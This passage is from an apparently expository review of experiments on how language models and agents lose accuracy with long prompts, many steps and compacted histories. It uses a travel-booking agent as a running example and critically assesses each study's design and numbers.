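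These are averages, so in principle the model could have failed on the problems that it couldn't recite. Simple arithmetic limits how far that can go. The share of problems that a model recites correctly but solves incorrectly is at least

recitation rate − accuracy.

For Llama on variable summation with essays, this is 83 − 11 = 72 per cent. Without filler, Llama recited every problem and got 4 per cent of the sums wrong, so failed recitations can't account for most of the drop.

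The same calculation gives much weaker evidence for two of the eight pairs of model and benchmark in the table. For Llama on GSM8K, at least 13.5 per cent of problems were recited but not solved in the long prompt, compared with at most 12.2 per cent in the short one. Mistral's recitation on MMLU fell by more than its accuracy did, so poor retrieval could explain the entire loss of accuracy. The other six pairs support the claim that accuracy can fall much further than the ability to recite.

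### Reciting a fact and using it

The recitation test shows that the model can retrieve the evidence when asked for it. In the call that measured accuracy, the model received no such request and may not have retrieved the evidence. Similarly, if a researcher paused the travel agent's run and asked for the approval rule, the model might quote it perfectly even if it had not retrieved the rule while comparing flights.

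Recitation may also be easier than the retrieval the task requires. To recite a list of 50 variables, the model starts at the top and copies, and each line it has written helps it find the next. To add three of them, it has to go straight to those three entries and ignore the other 47. A model could recite the whole list correctly but still fail to pick out the three values, and its wrong sums would then be retrieval failures. Masking doesn't rule this out, because the other 47 values are part of the evidence and remain visible.

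A better test would measure retrieval and problem-solving in the same response. Du and colleagues come close with prompts that tell the model to recite the problem and then answer it, but they score only the recitations. Scoring the answers too would have shown whether reciting the evidence first helps while all the filler is still in the prompt.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa, using prompts of 10,000 to a million characters and requiring the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. A wrong answer with the right citation would suggest that the model found the fact but misused it. The citation requirement may itself change the model's behavior, because the model must search for evidence, which is optional when it answers an ordinary question.

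### Distance and length

Moving the evidence next to the question is another test for retrieval failure. On variable summation, Llama lost 48 points when 30,000 whitespace tokens separated the evidence from the question, and 20 when the same whitespace came before the evidence. More than half of the loss therefore looked like a retrieval failure, even though Llama could usually recite the list. On MMLU, moving the evidence made almost no difference, with Llama losing 20.2 points in one arrangement and 19.4 in the other.

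Du and colleagues emphasise that accuracy still fell by 7 to 20 points at 30,000 tokens when the evidence came directly before the question and only whitespace preceded the evidence. They conclude that input length by itself hurts performance, regardless of retrieval quality or the amount of distraction.

The masking experiment is their strongest evidence against distraction. Llama's accuracy on variable summation still fell from 97 to 47 per cent when 30,000 masked tokens separated the evidence from the question. If distraction were the only problem with filler, masking it should have hurt accuracy no more than replacing it with whitespace. But at 15,000 tokens, Llama lost 24 points with masked filler and 12 with whitespace. The models may cope badly with a large gap in the visible text because they rarely or never saw one in training. Du and colleagues also link the losses to a bias towards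 certain positions, which models acquire in training.

Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of length. Masking removes the filler's content but leaves the evidence far from the question, while moving the evidence removes that distance but still makes the model process 30,000 whitespace tokens. Because no condition removes both the distance and the extra tokens, the results show that a long prompt can hurt performance in more than one way, but not that length alone, apart from distance and filler, is responsible.

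The exact sizes of the drops are also uncertain, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's score on GSM8K without filler varies from 64.2 to 70.6 per cent between their tables. Llama lost 70 points on variable summation with 26,250 masked tokens but only 50 with 30,000. Differences of a few points between conditions therefore mean little, but the drops of 50 points or more are much too large to dismiss as noise.

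The loss that remains on MMLU doesn't fit neatly as either a retrieval failure or a reasoning failure. Llama had the evidence right before the question, so the errors are hard to attribute to retrieval. It also answered more questions correctly when the prompt was short, so a general lack of reasoning ability can't explain them. For someone running an agent, this means that a reminder or a cleverer rule might not help, but a shorter context might.

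### Reciting first and solving from the recitation

Du and colleagues tried that repair using two calls. In the first, the model receives the long prompt and recites everything relevant to the question. In the second, it receives only the recitation and the question, and solves the problem.

For Mistral on GSM8K, with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The second call contained only what the model had copied out, so Mistral could extract enough from the long prompt to solve many problems that it failed when it had to find the information and solve the problem in a single call.

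The procedure removes the filler essays, puts the evidence next to the question and adds another call, so the 31-point gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Even without any filler, the procedure raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent, so about 6 of the 31 points may come from the additional call or from chance. Putting the recitation before the question but keeping the essays in the prompt would show how much of the remaining gain depends on removing them.

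GPT-4o gained less when Du and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions from the long-context benchmark RULER that require the model to find the relevant documents among many. Its accuracy rose from 68.4 to 72.4 per cent on the harder set at 32,000 tokens and stayed at 88.2 per cent on the easier set at 128,000 tokens.

The method depends on the first call finding every relevant fact. In the GSM8K prompts, the evidence is easy to select because it is at the top under its own heading. A travel-booking agent that copied out the facts relevant to its next booking might include the price, dates and baggage allowance but omit the approval rule, and the second call could not then apply that rule.

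### Larger and newer models

Du and colleagues also tested three closed models with whitespace between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every variable summation problem at every length, so not all language models collapse on this task as Llama and Mistral did. However, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens.

The researchers didn't measure recitation for the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so those results can't be used to assess performance under perfect retrieval. The results for Claude are also doubtful. The table has identical numbers for variable summation and HumanEval, which suggests a copying error. On MMLU, Claude's accuracy falls to 14.6 per cent, well below chance, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer.

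Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B date from 2024, so applying their losses to a current agent is risky. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests more recent models on GSM8K problems placed at different positions in filler, with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. The models are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

But the paper reports no scores without filler for these four models. The nearest substitute is accuracy with the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt. This works for comparing positions, but it hides any loss caused by the first 8,000 tokens, and Llama and Mistral lost much of their accuracy within that length. To repeat Du and colleagues' main comparison on current models, researchers would need to run the same questions as bare problems and in long prompts, and include a recitation test.

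### Fixing a bug with every needed file in the prompt

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, used a task closer to the work of coding agents. They took 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. For each problem, they built a 64,000-token prompt from the project's code, including every file that the correct repair changes. The model had to write the whole repair in a single reply. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7 per cent of the bugs, and GPT-5-nano fixed none.

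The paper calls this set-up perfect retrieval, meaning that the needed files are in the prompt. Du and colleagues use the phrase differently. Nobody checked whether the models could find or recite the relevant lines among the rest of the code. The experiment therefore rules out missing files as the cause, but the models could still have failed either to retrieve the relevant lines from the prompt or to reason correctly.

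Raju and colleagues also did not test a matched short prompt, with the same bug and needed files but without the additional code. This would show how many of these bugs the models can fix in one reply. Instead, they compare the results with those of an agent. GPT-5-nano fixed 31 per cent of 100 bugs when it worked step by step through a command line, usually in conversations of less than 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. An agent can open files, run commands and correct itself, so the difference between 31 and 0 per cent reflects much more than length. They did not run Qwen3-Coder as an agent, so there is no comparison for its 7 per cent.

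The errors point to several causes. Some repairs named files that don't exist in the project, possibly because the model failed to retrieve the right name. Others had wrong line numbers in the header that tells a program where to apply the change. This looks more like an execution failure, since even a correct idea fails if the program can't apply it. Raju and colleagues conclude that long prompts exceed the models' effective reasoning capacity. Their results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit models that understood many of the bugs and couldn't write a valid repair by hand.

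*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) varies how much code a model receives for the same bug, which provides part of the missing comparison. More code sometimes made the repair worse. For one bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, the model wrote a small, correct repair when given only the faulty file, but a speculative redesign when given broader context. For other bugs, the model needed the additional code to understand the problem. Adding files changes both the information in the prompt and its length, so even a comparison with a matched short prompt would measure the two effects together unless the added code were irrelevant to the bug.

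## Agent experiments that vary position, steps and tokens

Du and colleagues could put 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question because nothing in the essays depended on the evidence. An agent's history is harder to edit. By step 70 of the travel booking, the model has written much of its own context, including its reasons for choosing one airline over another, and has based each search on the results of earlier ones. If a researcher deletes or moves a message in the middle, later steps may no longer make sense.

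An agent run can also be long in tokens or in steps. One search that returns 10,000 tokens of flight data makes the context much longer but adds only one step. Fifty short calls that each check one seat may add fewer tokens, but they give the agent fifty chances to make a mistake. Steps and tokens usually grow together, so a higher failure rate in long runs doesn't show which one causes the failures. If the amount of text is the problem, the agent probably has trouble finding facts, and a shorter context should help. A large number of steps could instead cause problems because small execution failures add up, even when the agent finds nearly every fact it needs.

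### Moving a fact within a history

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the approval rule at step 4 is simply too far from the booking at step 70. They could make copies of the run in which the user states the rule at step 4, 35 or 65. But the agent may have mentioned the 400-euro limit at step 20, when it dropped a flight from its list. If the rule now arrives at step 35, that remark refers to a rule the user hasn't stated yet. Rerunning the agent from the edit removes the contradiction but creates a different run, perhaps one in which the agent never considers the 520-euro flight. The comparison isolates the effect of distance only if nothing between the old and new positions depends on the rule.

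This may be why such experiments seem rare. Most experiments on agents change the length of the history but not the order of the facts. The nearest thing to a test of order is in *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026), where the agents read long documents instead of acting through tools. These agents read one chunk at a time, update a short set of notes after each, and answer a question from the notes alone.

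The researchers built documents of 8,000 to a million tokens in which the only fact explicitly related to the question comes late. Some earlier facts look irrelevant until the agent reaches that one, so the agent tends to leave them out of its notes. A travel-booking agent could make the same mistake if it read at step 10 that Dana was on leave in May and learned only at step 60 that Dana had to approve the fare.

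Ji and colleagues tested two existing designs. MemAgent, which reads the document once and keeps notes, did better than the plain model. ReMemR1, which can also search its earlier notes, did worse than the plain model, and its accuracy sometimes stalled or fell after it read the fact placed late in the document. Both designs improved when the agent could reread the document with a more specific question, and more passes helped further. This is consistent with the agents having lost the early facts, since searching old notes can't recover a fact that was never written down. But rereading also gives the agent more computation. The experiment also doesn't show how much the order of the facts matters, because every document placed that fact late. Measuring the effect of order would require running the same documents with the late fact moved to the front.

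### How quickly success falls with more steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to determine whether steps or tokens cause the decline. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on four artificial tasks, each with a program that checks the answer exactly:

- In Ledger, the model updates several account balances and reports one of them.
- In Refchain, it follows one variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractors and reports the final value.
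- In Cipher, it applies a series of edits to a short string.
- In ToolQA, it inspects the nodes of a hidden chain with a tool. Each node reveals the next, so the model can't plan the route in advance.

ToolQA is closest to a real agent run, and scores fell most steeply on it. Seven of the nine models always reached the target when it was 2 steps away. At 16 steps, no model succeeded more than 33 per cent of the time. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each model and length, so individual figures are rough. Some scores also rose as the number of steps increased. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7 per cent of the time at 4 steps and 33 per cent at 16, which is hard to explain if longer chains only add chances to fail.

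Among the other three tasks, success fell least on Refchain and most on Cipher. This suggests that models can still find a value among distractors at lengths where they can no longer carry out a procedure. However, the two tasks may not require the same number of dependent steps. If each assignment in Refchain replaces the previous value, the model needs only the last one, however long the series, whereas an early wrong edit in Cipher makes everything after it wrong.

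Mittal compared several curves and found that a geometric one, the *p*^*t* formula for independent steps, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The study then uses a mean reliability of 0.61 per step to project success on real benchmarks, giving 0.42 for tasks of 8 steps and 0.24 for tasks of 100. These projections don't follow from the formula, since

0.61^8 ≈ 0.02.

No single per-step reliability could produce both success rates, because 0.42 at 8 steps would require about 0.90 per step and 0.24 at 100 steps would require about 0.986.

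One possible explanation is that the projections average the curves of many model-task pairs. If half the pairs had a reliability of 1 and half had 0.22, the mean would be 0.61 and average success at 8 steps would be about 0.50, because the perfect pairs would never fail. The mean would then poorly describe how any particular agent's success declines. Either way, the projected figures are not a sound estimate of production agents' performance.

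The choice of models also limits the results. The models include Llama-3.2-1B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3-Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Many are small, and none is a frontier model of 2026. Some failures had little to do with memory or inference. In 21 per cent of runs, the model wrote at least one reply that the program couldn't read as a valid action, and this became more common as runs got longer.

### Cutting the tokens but keeping the steps

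To separate steps from tokens, Mittal gave the models the same Ledger, Refchain and Cipher problems in three forms. In the natural form, the model receives one instruction per turn and keeps the full history. In the compressed form, the instructions and number of turns are the same, but the model sees only recent history and a state carried forward from earlier turns. In the padded form, which contains no filler despite its name, the model receives all the instructions in a single turn.

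The study measures the decline on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds of success. Each time the number of steps doubled, the logit fell by 0.44 in the natural form, 0.69 in the compressed form and 0.40 in the padded form, which multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64, 0.50 and 0.67 respectively. After one doubling, an 80 per cent success rate would fall to about 72 per cent in the natural form, 67 per cent in the compressed form and 73 per cent in the padded form.

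Mittal concludes that the number of steps caused the decline, not the length of the context, because success fell faster when the models had less text to read. But the compressed form also removes content, so if the carried state contains a wrong balance, the model can no longer go back to the original instructions and correct it. The compressed runs may have done worse because of these lost facts, even if long contexts also hurt performance. Testing the effect of length directly would require a fourth form with the same steps and all the original content plus irrelevant text.

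Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result in their running-total task, where Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it was given only its most recent turns. The task required only the latest total, the dictionary and the next word, so dropping older turns removed many of the model's earlier mistakes from its context without removing anything it needed. The effect of a shorter history therefore depends largely on whether the agent still needs anything in the discarded part.

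*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also varies the amount of text without changing the number of steps. The agent transforms tables through 4, 8 or 16 tool calls. At each step, it receives a list of the tables made so far and a choice between two calls. In the full view, the prompt shows the contents of every table, while in the compact view it names every table but shows the contents of only those that the correct next call uses.

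They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on 4-step workflows, then tested it on longer ones, with 20 tasks per condition. In the full view, it completed 5 of the 8-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. In the compact view, it completed all 20 of the 8-step tasks and 18 of the 16-step tasks. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and no special training completed none of the 16-step tasks in the full view and 16 in the compact view. A model with 27 billion parameters, also without special training, completed 16 and 20. The two smaller models could handle 16 steps when they saw less at each step, so the number of steps can't explain their failure in the full view.

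But the compact view also reveals which tables matter, which is part of the answer. Nie and colleagues checked this by adding a line to both views that names the tables needed next. The hint improved results in the full view for the model trained on short workflows, but did not close the gap between the views. Some of the remaining gap may arise because a long state looks unlike what the model saw in training. When they trained the smallest model on 16-step workflows in the compact view, it completed all 50 test tasks in that view and none in the full view, with each of three random seeds.

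### Dividing the same text or work into turns

*Tokens* can also stay fixed while the number of turns changes. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a guessing game in which a player identifies a hidden item, such as a Pokémon, from its attributes. The player searches with a tool, makes a guess and learns which attributes were right. A rule-based program played the game and recorded histories of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Models then answered questions about these histories.

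In the concise format, the search tool returns only the items that match every attribute, so filling the chosen length can take hundreds of turns. In the verbose format, the tool returns a separate full list for each attribute, which fills the same length in far fewer turns. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 with histories of 128,000 tokens. The third column gives the adequate context length, which is Fang and colleagues' term for the amount of text the model has to go through to collect the evidence for one question.

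| Format | Source of the answer | Tokens needed per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, many turns | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise, many turns | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose, few turns | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Verbose, few turns | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranged from 25 to 68 per cent at the same total length, so total length alone doesn't determine difficulty. More turns made questions about feedback harder and questions about search results easier. In all four cases, accuracy fell as the amount of necessary text rose.

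This fits a retrieval explanation, but the questions also change with the format. A history with fewer turns contains fewer pieces of feedback, so a question about how often some result occurred requires less counting. The model could make fewer mistakes because it has less to find, less to count, or both. The experiment also can't show how a model copes with its own earlier reasoning and mistakes, because a program wrote the whole history. In that respect it is more like a single-prompt test than a live run.

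Fang and colleagues also found that a right answer doesn't prove that the model recovered the facts from its history. In one task, the model had to combine all the clues to name the hidden item. GPT-4.1 got roughly 30 to 40 per cent right in shorter histories with real Pokémon names, but nearly every model scored close to zero when abstract codes replaced the names and attributes, even though the clues had the same logical form. With the real names, the models probably used what they already knew about Pokémon to fill gaps in their reading or reasoning.

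The effect of splitting work into turns also varies between models. Sinha and colleagues held the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse when it had many simple turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very few or very many additions per turn and badly in between. Splitting a task into smaller turns therefore does not reliably make an agent more accurate, and a result from one model may not apply to another. In Mittal's padded form, success started lower than in the natural form but declined at about the same rate.

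### Errors that breed errors

A model's mistakes stay in its context for the rest of a run, which can't happen in a prompt padded with essays. Mittal found that average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, and that models rarely recovered from a first error. Some of this could be carry-over, since a balance miscalculated at step 5 is still wrong at step 30 even if every later operation is correct.

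Sinha and colleagues avoid that problem by scoring each update separately. A turn counts as correct if the model correctly adds the next number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as runs grew longer. The decline could come from the longer context or from the errors in it, so they replaced the model's earlier replies with totals they wrote in the same format and varied how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

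With an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which points to an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong totals into a history of the same length. The largest models tested this way, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors. Greater size largely solved the length problem over 100 turns but did not stop past errors from causing new ones.

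The scoring would also count a model as wrong if it noticed the planted errors and returned to the true total. This is unlikely to explain much, because the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working, and recomputing a hundred additions that way would be very difficult.

The thinking Qwen3 models did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and the experiment removed the reasoning from previous turns, so it is hard to tell whether training made the models resistant to past mistakes or the shorter history reduced the influence of those mistakes. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not prevent the effect in Gemma3 models. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

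Models were almost perfect at lookup and addition when tested on each separately, so neither alone explains the errors in this task. When Sinha and colleagues gave them each number directly, the models did much better on the running total, though their accuracy still declined slowly. The errors that disappeared therefore count as retrieval failures, even though the same models rarely misread a number when lookup was the only task. Looking up numbers while keeping a running total seems to be harder than doing either alone.

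Restoring a correct history before each decision can show whether a later mistake depends on earlier ones. Nie and colleagues did this with the model trained on 4-step workflows. In 16-step tasks, it chose the right call 50.4 per cent of the time after the fourth step in the full view, about what it would achieve by guessing between the two available calls. In the compact view it chose correctly 98.3 per cent of the time. Its own earlier errors could not have caused the failures in the full view, because the restored history contained none.

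Evidence from realistic tasks is much less precise. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld resembled this pattern. An agent that repeats a bad search may be copying its own mistake, or it may face the same obstacle each time and have no better idea. Researchers could distinguish the two by replacing the earlier failures with successes and changing the environment to match.

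In the travel example, suppose the agent has already booked three fares above 400 euros without asking. It might make a fourth unapproved booking because it is imitating the first three, even if the rule is easy to find. A researcher could test this by starting from a history in which the agent asked for approval each time and the booking system recorded the approvals. Repeating the rule in the original history would not test this, because the three unapproved bookings would still be there.

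### Larger environments for the same request

The tests above are simpler than most work companies give to agents. *LOCA-bench* uses more realistic tasks, such as reading course pages and emails and entering every final exam in a spreadsheet. The request stays the same while the amount of information in the environment grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The benchmark has 15 tasks with five versions of each at every size, and a program checks the final state of the files and databases.

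Accuracy fell sharply for every model. Claude-4.5-Opus completed 96.0 per cent of tasks at the smallest size and 14.7 per cent at the largest. GPT-5.2-Medium fell from 72.0 to 21.3 per cent, and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 74.7 to 2.7 per cent. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. Still, the results show that success on a small version of a task can be a poor predictor of success on a large one.

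Longer context may not have caused the fall in accuracy. An environment with more courses can also have more exams to find and record, and one wrong entry fails the whole task. An agent that gets each entry right 98 per cent of the time will complete a list of 10 correctly in about 82 per cent of attempts and a list of 50 in about 36 per cent. Accuracy would fall by more than half even though the agent handled each exam equally well.

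The agents never loaded some of the facts they needed. The number of tool calls rose with the size of the environment but mostly levelled off after 96,000 tokens, although there was more to read. In one run, the agent had to search a shop's more than 200 products for ones that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. The model could not retrieve the other products from its context because it had never loaded them. *LOCA-bench* also gives an example of declining reasoning in which the agent ignored exam details in emails and never opened the page that listed the courses. That is at least partly a failure to gather information.

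Some models may also have lost facts when their context was truncated. Claude-4.5-Opus had a window of 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had one of 130,000, and the test dropped the oldest text when a run exceeded the limit. In the largest environments, these two models could no longer see everything they had read. They made more tool calls than the other models, partly to fetch missing information again. Their scores at 256,000 tokens therefore measure how well they handled truncation as well as long context.

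Every model tested was more accurate when it could write code that calls the tools. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-Medium improved from 38.7 to 49.3 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 10.7 to 24.0. The code can go through every page of a catalogue and return only the products that match, so the model reads less text. It also replaces dozens of separate decisions with one loop and makes the agent less likely to stop after the first page. Because all three change at once, the gain doesn't show whether tokens, steps or poor exploration had caused the failures.

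### Unrelated tasks between two related ones

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lengthened the agent's history while keeping the task the same. They split each of 56 tasks on real websites into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, the agent might look for hotels near an airport and later be asked to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

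Without the added tasks, the agents completed 40 to 50 per cent of the second parts. With a history of 150,000 tokens, the completion rate fell from 44.4 to 2.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 46.2 to 21.2 per cent for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Many runs ended because the agent reached the step limit while repeating an action that did not work, even though its instructions included a way to break out of loops. Others ended because the agent browsed the wrong site or declared the task finished too early.

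Chung and colleagues also recorded whether the agent returned to the right website, and counted a return as successful retrieval. The last column below is calculated from their figures, which combine all the lengths they tested.

| Model | Returned and completed the task | Returned but failed | Did not return | Success among runs that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 25.1% | 26.9% | 48.0% | 48% |
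| GPT-4.1 | 7.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Llama 4 | 17.1% | 42.9% | 40.0% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 21.7% | 37.4% | 40.9% | 37% |

Agents often failed even without added tasks, so the "returned but failed" column does not give the share of reasoning failures. Claude 3.7 succeeded in 48 per cent of the runs in which it returned to the original site, within the 40 to 50 per cent range for runs with no added tasks. Its lower success rate with added tasks therefore seems to come mostly from failing to return. GPT-4.1 did worse than its baseline even when it returned, so something else also went wrong. These comparisons are rough, because the agents may have returned more often on easier tasks.

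Returning to the right site is also a weak test of retrieval. In one run, the agent had to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas, but it went back to the cruise company's website and searched for cruises in general. This would count as successful retrieval in the table, although the agent had not recovered the route. The researchers tried asking the model to summarize the relevant history before each action, which modestly improved results for three of the four models at 150,000 tokens. In a few runs, the agent retrieved the right information in its summary but still carried on with the last unrelated task.

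When the researchers inserted the added tasks, they also moved the browser to the page where the last one ended, so the runs differed in more than length. In the runs with no added tasks, the agent was still on the page it needed and did not have to remember the site. With the added tasks, it started on another site, with the record of a different job just before the new request. When it failed to return to the original site, it usually continued that job. Even a very short interruption might have caused some of these errors. Leaving the browser on the original site, or adding a single short task and then moving the browser, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of interruption.

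The content of the added text needs the same care. In the travel run, a paragraph about airport architecture would mostly add length, while a list of other fares would also add flights that the agent might book.

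## Summarising, cutting or deleting the history

In experiments that gave models less text, Mittal's agents did worse, but one of Sinha and colleagues' models stayed accurate for longer. Agents in ordinary use also lose part of their history through compaction. Researchers can study this by branching a run just before a compaction, then continuing one branch with the full history and the other with the shortened history.

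After a compaction, the agent usually continues from its fixed instructions and the summary, often with the latest exchange as well. Each summary builds on the previous one, so if the first summary omits a fact, later ones will lack it too unless the agent comes across it again.

Some agents keep the user's first message word for word during compaction, but in the agent that Salle and colleagues tested, the summary replaces that message too. The approval rule in the travel booking came at step 4, after the first message, so either design could lose it.

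### Four changes at once

Suppose the travel agent's context fills up at step 50, and a 2,000-token summary replaces 60,000 tokens of history. The summary omits the approval rule and three failed attempts to reserve a connection that no longer runs. It also records that the user chose the afternoon flight, when the user had only asked whether there was one.

If the agent then books the 520-euro flight without asking, it may have lost the rule, or it may have treated a false statement about the user's choice as permission. If the agent does better than one with the full history, the shorter text may have made the remaining facts easier to find, or the agent may have stopped retrying a connection that doesn't exist. Comparing the full history with a summary can't distinguish these explanations, so each needs its own comparison.

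| Change | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Less text | The summary alone, and the summary padded with neutral text to the length of the full history |
| Missing facts | The summary with the omitted facts added, and the summary with a placebo of the same length added |
| Altered facts | The summary as written, and a copy with the false entries corrected |
| No traces of failure | The full history, and a copy in which neutral text of the same length replaces the failed attempts |

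Compaction also turns a sequence of actions and results into prose, which may make it harder for the model to tell how far it has got. Comparing a summary with an equally long piece of the original history partly tests this, but the two will usually contain different facts. None of the experiments below includes all of these comparisons.

### Continuing successful runs from a summary

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often compaction spoils a run that was going well. They kept 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs: 79 web searches, 96 software bugs and 25 office tasks. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and a model compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary in the restored environment, limited to the number of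 actions the original run had used after that point.

The agent worked from summaries written by each of twelve models in turn. It completed 68.5 per cent of the tasks with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5, and 46.0 per cent with those from the worst. The average was 56.7 per cent. Only the summaries differed between these conditions, so their quality affected how many tasks the agent completed.

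It is less clear how much of the loss from 100 per cent compaction caused, because the main results include no branch that continues with the full history under the same action limit. Such a branch would probably fall well short of 100 per cent, since some tasks that the agent solves unreliably would pass the screening. An agent that solves a task 80 per cent of the time has about a 51 per cent chance of solving it three times in a row.

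The action limit is a bigger problem. If nothing about the run changes, a fresh continuation is as likely to need more actions than the original as fewer, so it has about an even chance of running out unless it needs exactly the same number or the agent adapts to the limit. Exact matches are probably common in short coding runs, but the limit alone could still account for a good part of the loss.

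Another experiment in *CompAct-Bench* shows how much a coding agent can recover from files. The agent continued without any history or summary, using either the original files or the files as they stood when the run stopped. The table compares its success in these two cases with its success when it had both the changed files and a summary.

| Point where the run stopped | Original files, no history | Changed files, no history | Changed files and summary |
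|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The summary added nothing to what the agent could learn from the files at the first point, but added about 14 percentage points at the later ones. The first column also shows the effect of the action limit. An agent that starts again from the original files has no earlier work to forget, but it solved fewer than half of these tasks with the number of actions left at the 25 per cent point.

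Search runs succeeded less often the later compaction happened, with average success falling from 52.9 to 42.6 to 34.6 per cent. A search agent's evidence is mostly in its context, so later compaction can remove more of it, and repeating the searches uses up the agent's limited actions.

The researchers also labelled errors in the summaries from failed runs. Agents repeated completed work more often, by 18.2 percentage points, when a summary had omitted something critical. They committed to something they hadn't checked more often, by 10.5 points, when a summary had distorted the goal or a constraint. These patterns make sense, but the labels cover only failed runs, and summaries in successful runs may have contained many of the same errors without doing harm.

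The compression was also severe. Coding histories at the earliest point averaged 2,300 tokens, so a summary at the target length could be only about 230 tokens long. An agent that compacts several hundred thousand tokens usually has room for a much longer summary.

### A summary compared with plain truncation

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries with truncation, which keeps only the latest messages. The comparison used AppWorld, where an agent can query the simulated apps again for anything it has forgotten. The model MiniMax-M3 acted as the agent and wrote the summaries.

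When the context limit was 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, truncating the history did as well as summarising it or slightly better. At 2,000 tokens, the agent completed 72.8 per cent of tasks with summaries and 42.2 per cent with truncation. At every limit, both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

The researchers then looked at the last decision before a run ended. They kept the task, the environment and the decision the same and sampled ten next actions with each version of the history. With the 2,000-token limit, the model ended the run in 44.6 per cent of samples with the summary, 77.2 per cent with the truncated history and 66.6 per cent with the full history. With the summary, it more often kept working or added an answer that the task didn't call for.

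The summary and the truncated history had the same token limit, so the amount of text can't easily explain the difference of 33 percentage points. The recent messages show the last action and its result in order, which may make it easier for the model to detect that the work is finished. But a higher rate of stopping isn't always better, because a model without the early history may also stop when it has no record of what remains. This would fit truncation's poor results on whole tasks at this limit.

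A further test focused on the newest messages. The researchers took the previous summary and added those messages word for word, in compressed form or not at all. They measured how far the model's choice of next action moved from its choice with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.149 with the original messages, 0.233 with the compressed ones and 0.289 with none. Compression thus produced 60 per cent of the shift that leaving the messages out altogether produced:

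(0.233 − 0.149) / (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.60.

This measures change but doesn't show whether the change was for better or worse. To find out, Min and colleagues restored 590 saved states and let the agent take up to five actions with either the original recent messages or the new summary. The summary led to 0.108 more blocked or failed actions per run at the first step, and the agent repeated more of its earlier calls. The cause of this harm is uncertain. The researchers give three possibilities: the summary left something out, it misdescribed the progress made, or the model used the information in it less well. The first two are defects in the summary, while the third would be a case of unused facts.

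### Plans that the summary adds

Summaries also contain things that were never in the history. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected the instructions that 29 agent systems give to the model that writes the summary. Twenty-one of the systems require the model to record decisions or next steps, which leaves it to work out what the agent should do.

One study examined 667 summaries from AppWorld runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the agent and wrote the summaries. An automatic judge checked whether each entry had a source in a tool result or the previous summary. It found no source for 3.4 per cent of exact identifiers, 67.7 per cent of open tasks and 86.1 per cent of pending user requests. These figures are upper limits because the judge tends to miss real sources. It also didn't count the user's original request as a source, since the agent still has that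 message, so an entry without a source may accurately restate the request.

Some restatements changed the meaning. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded a plan to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

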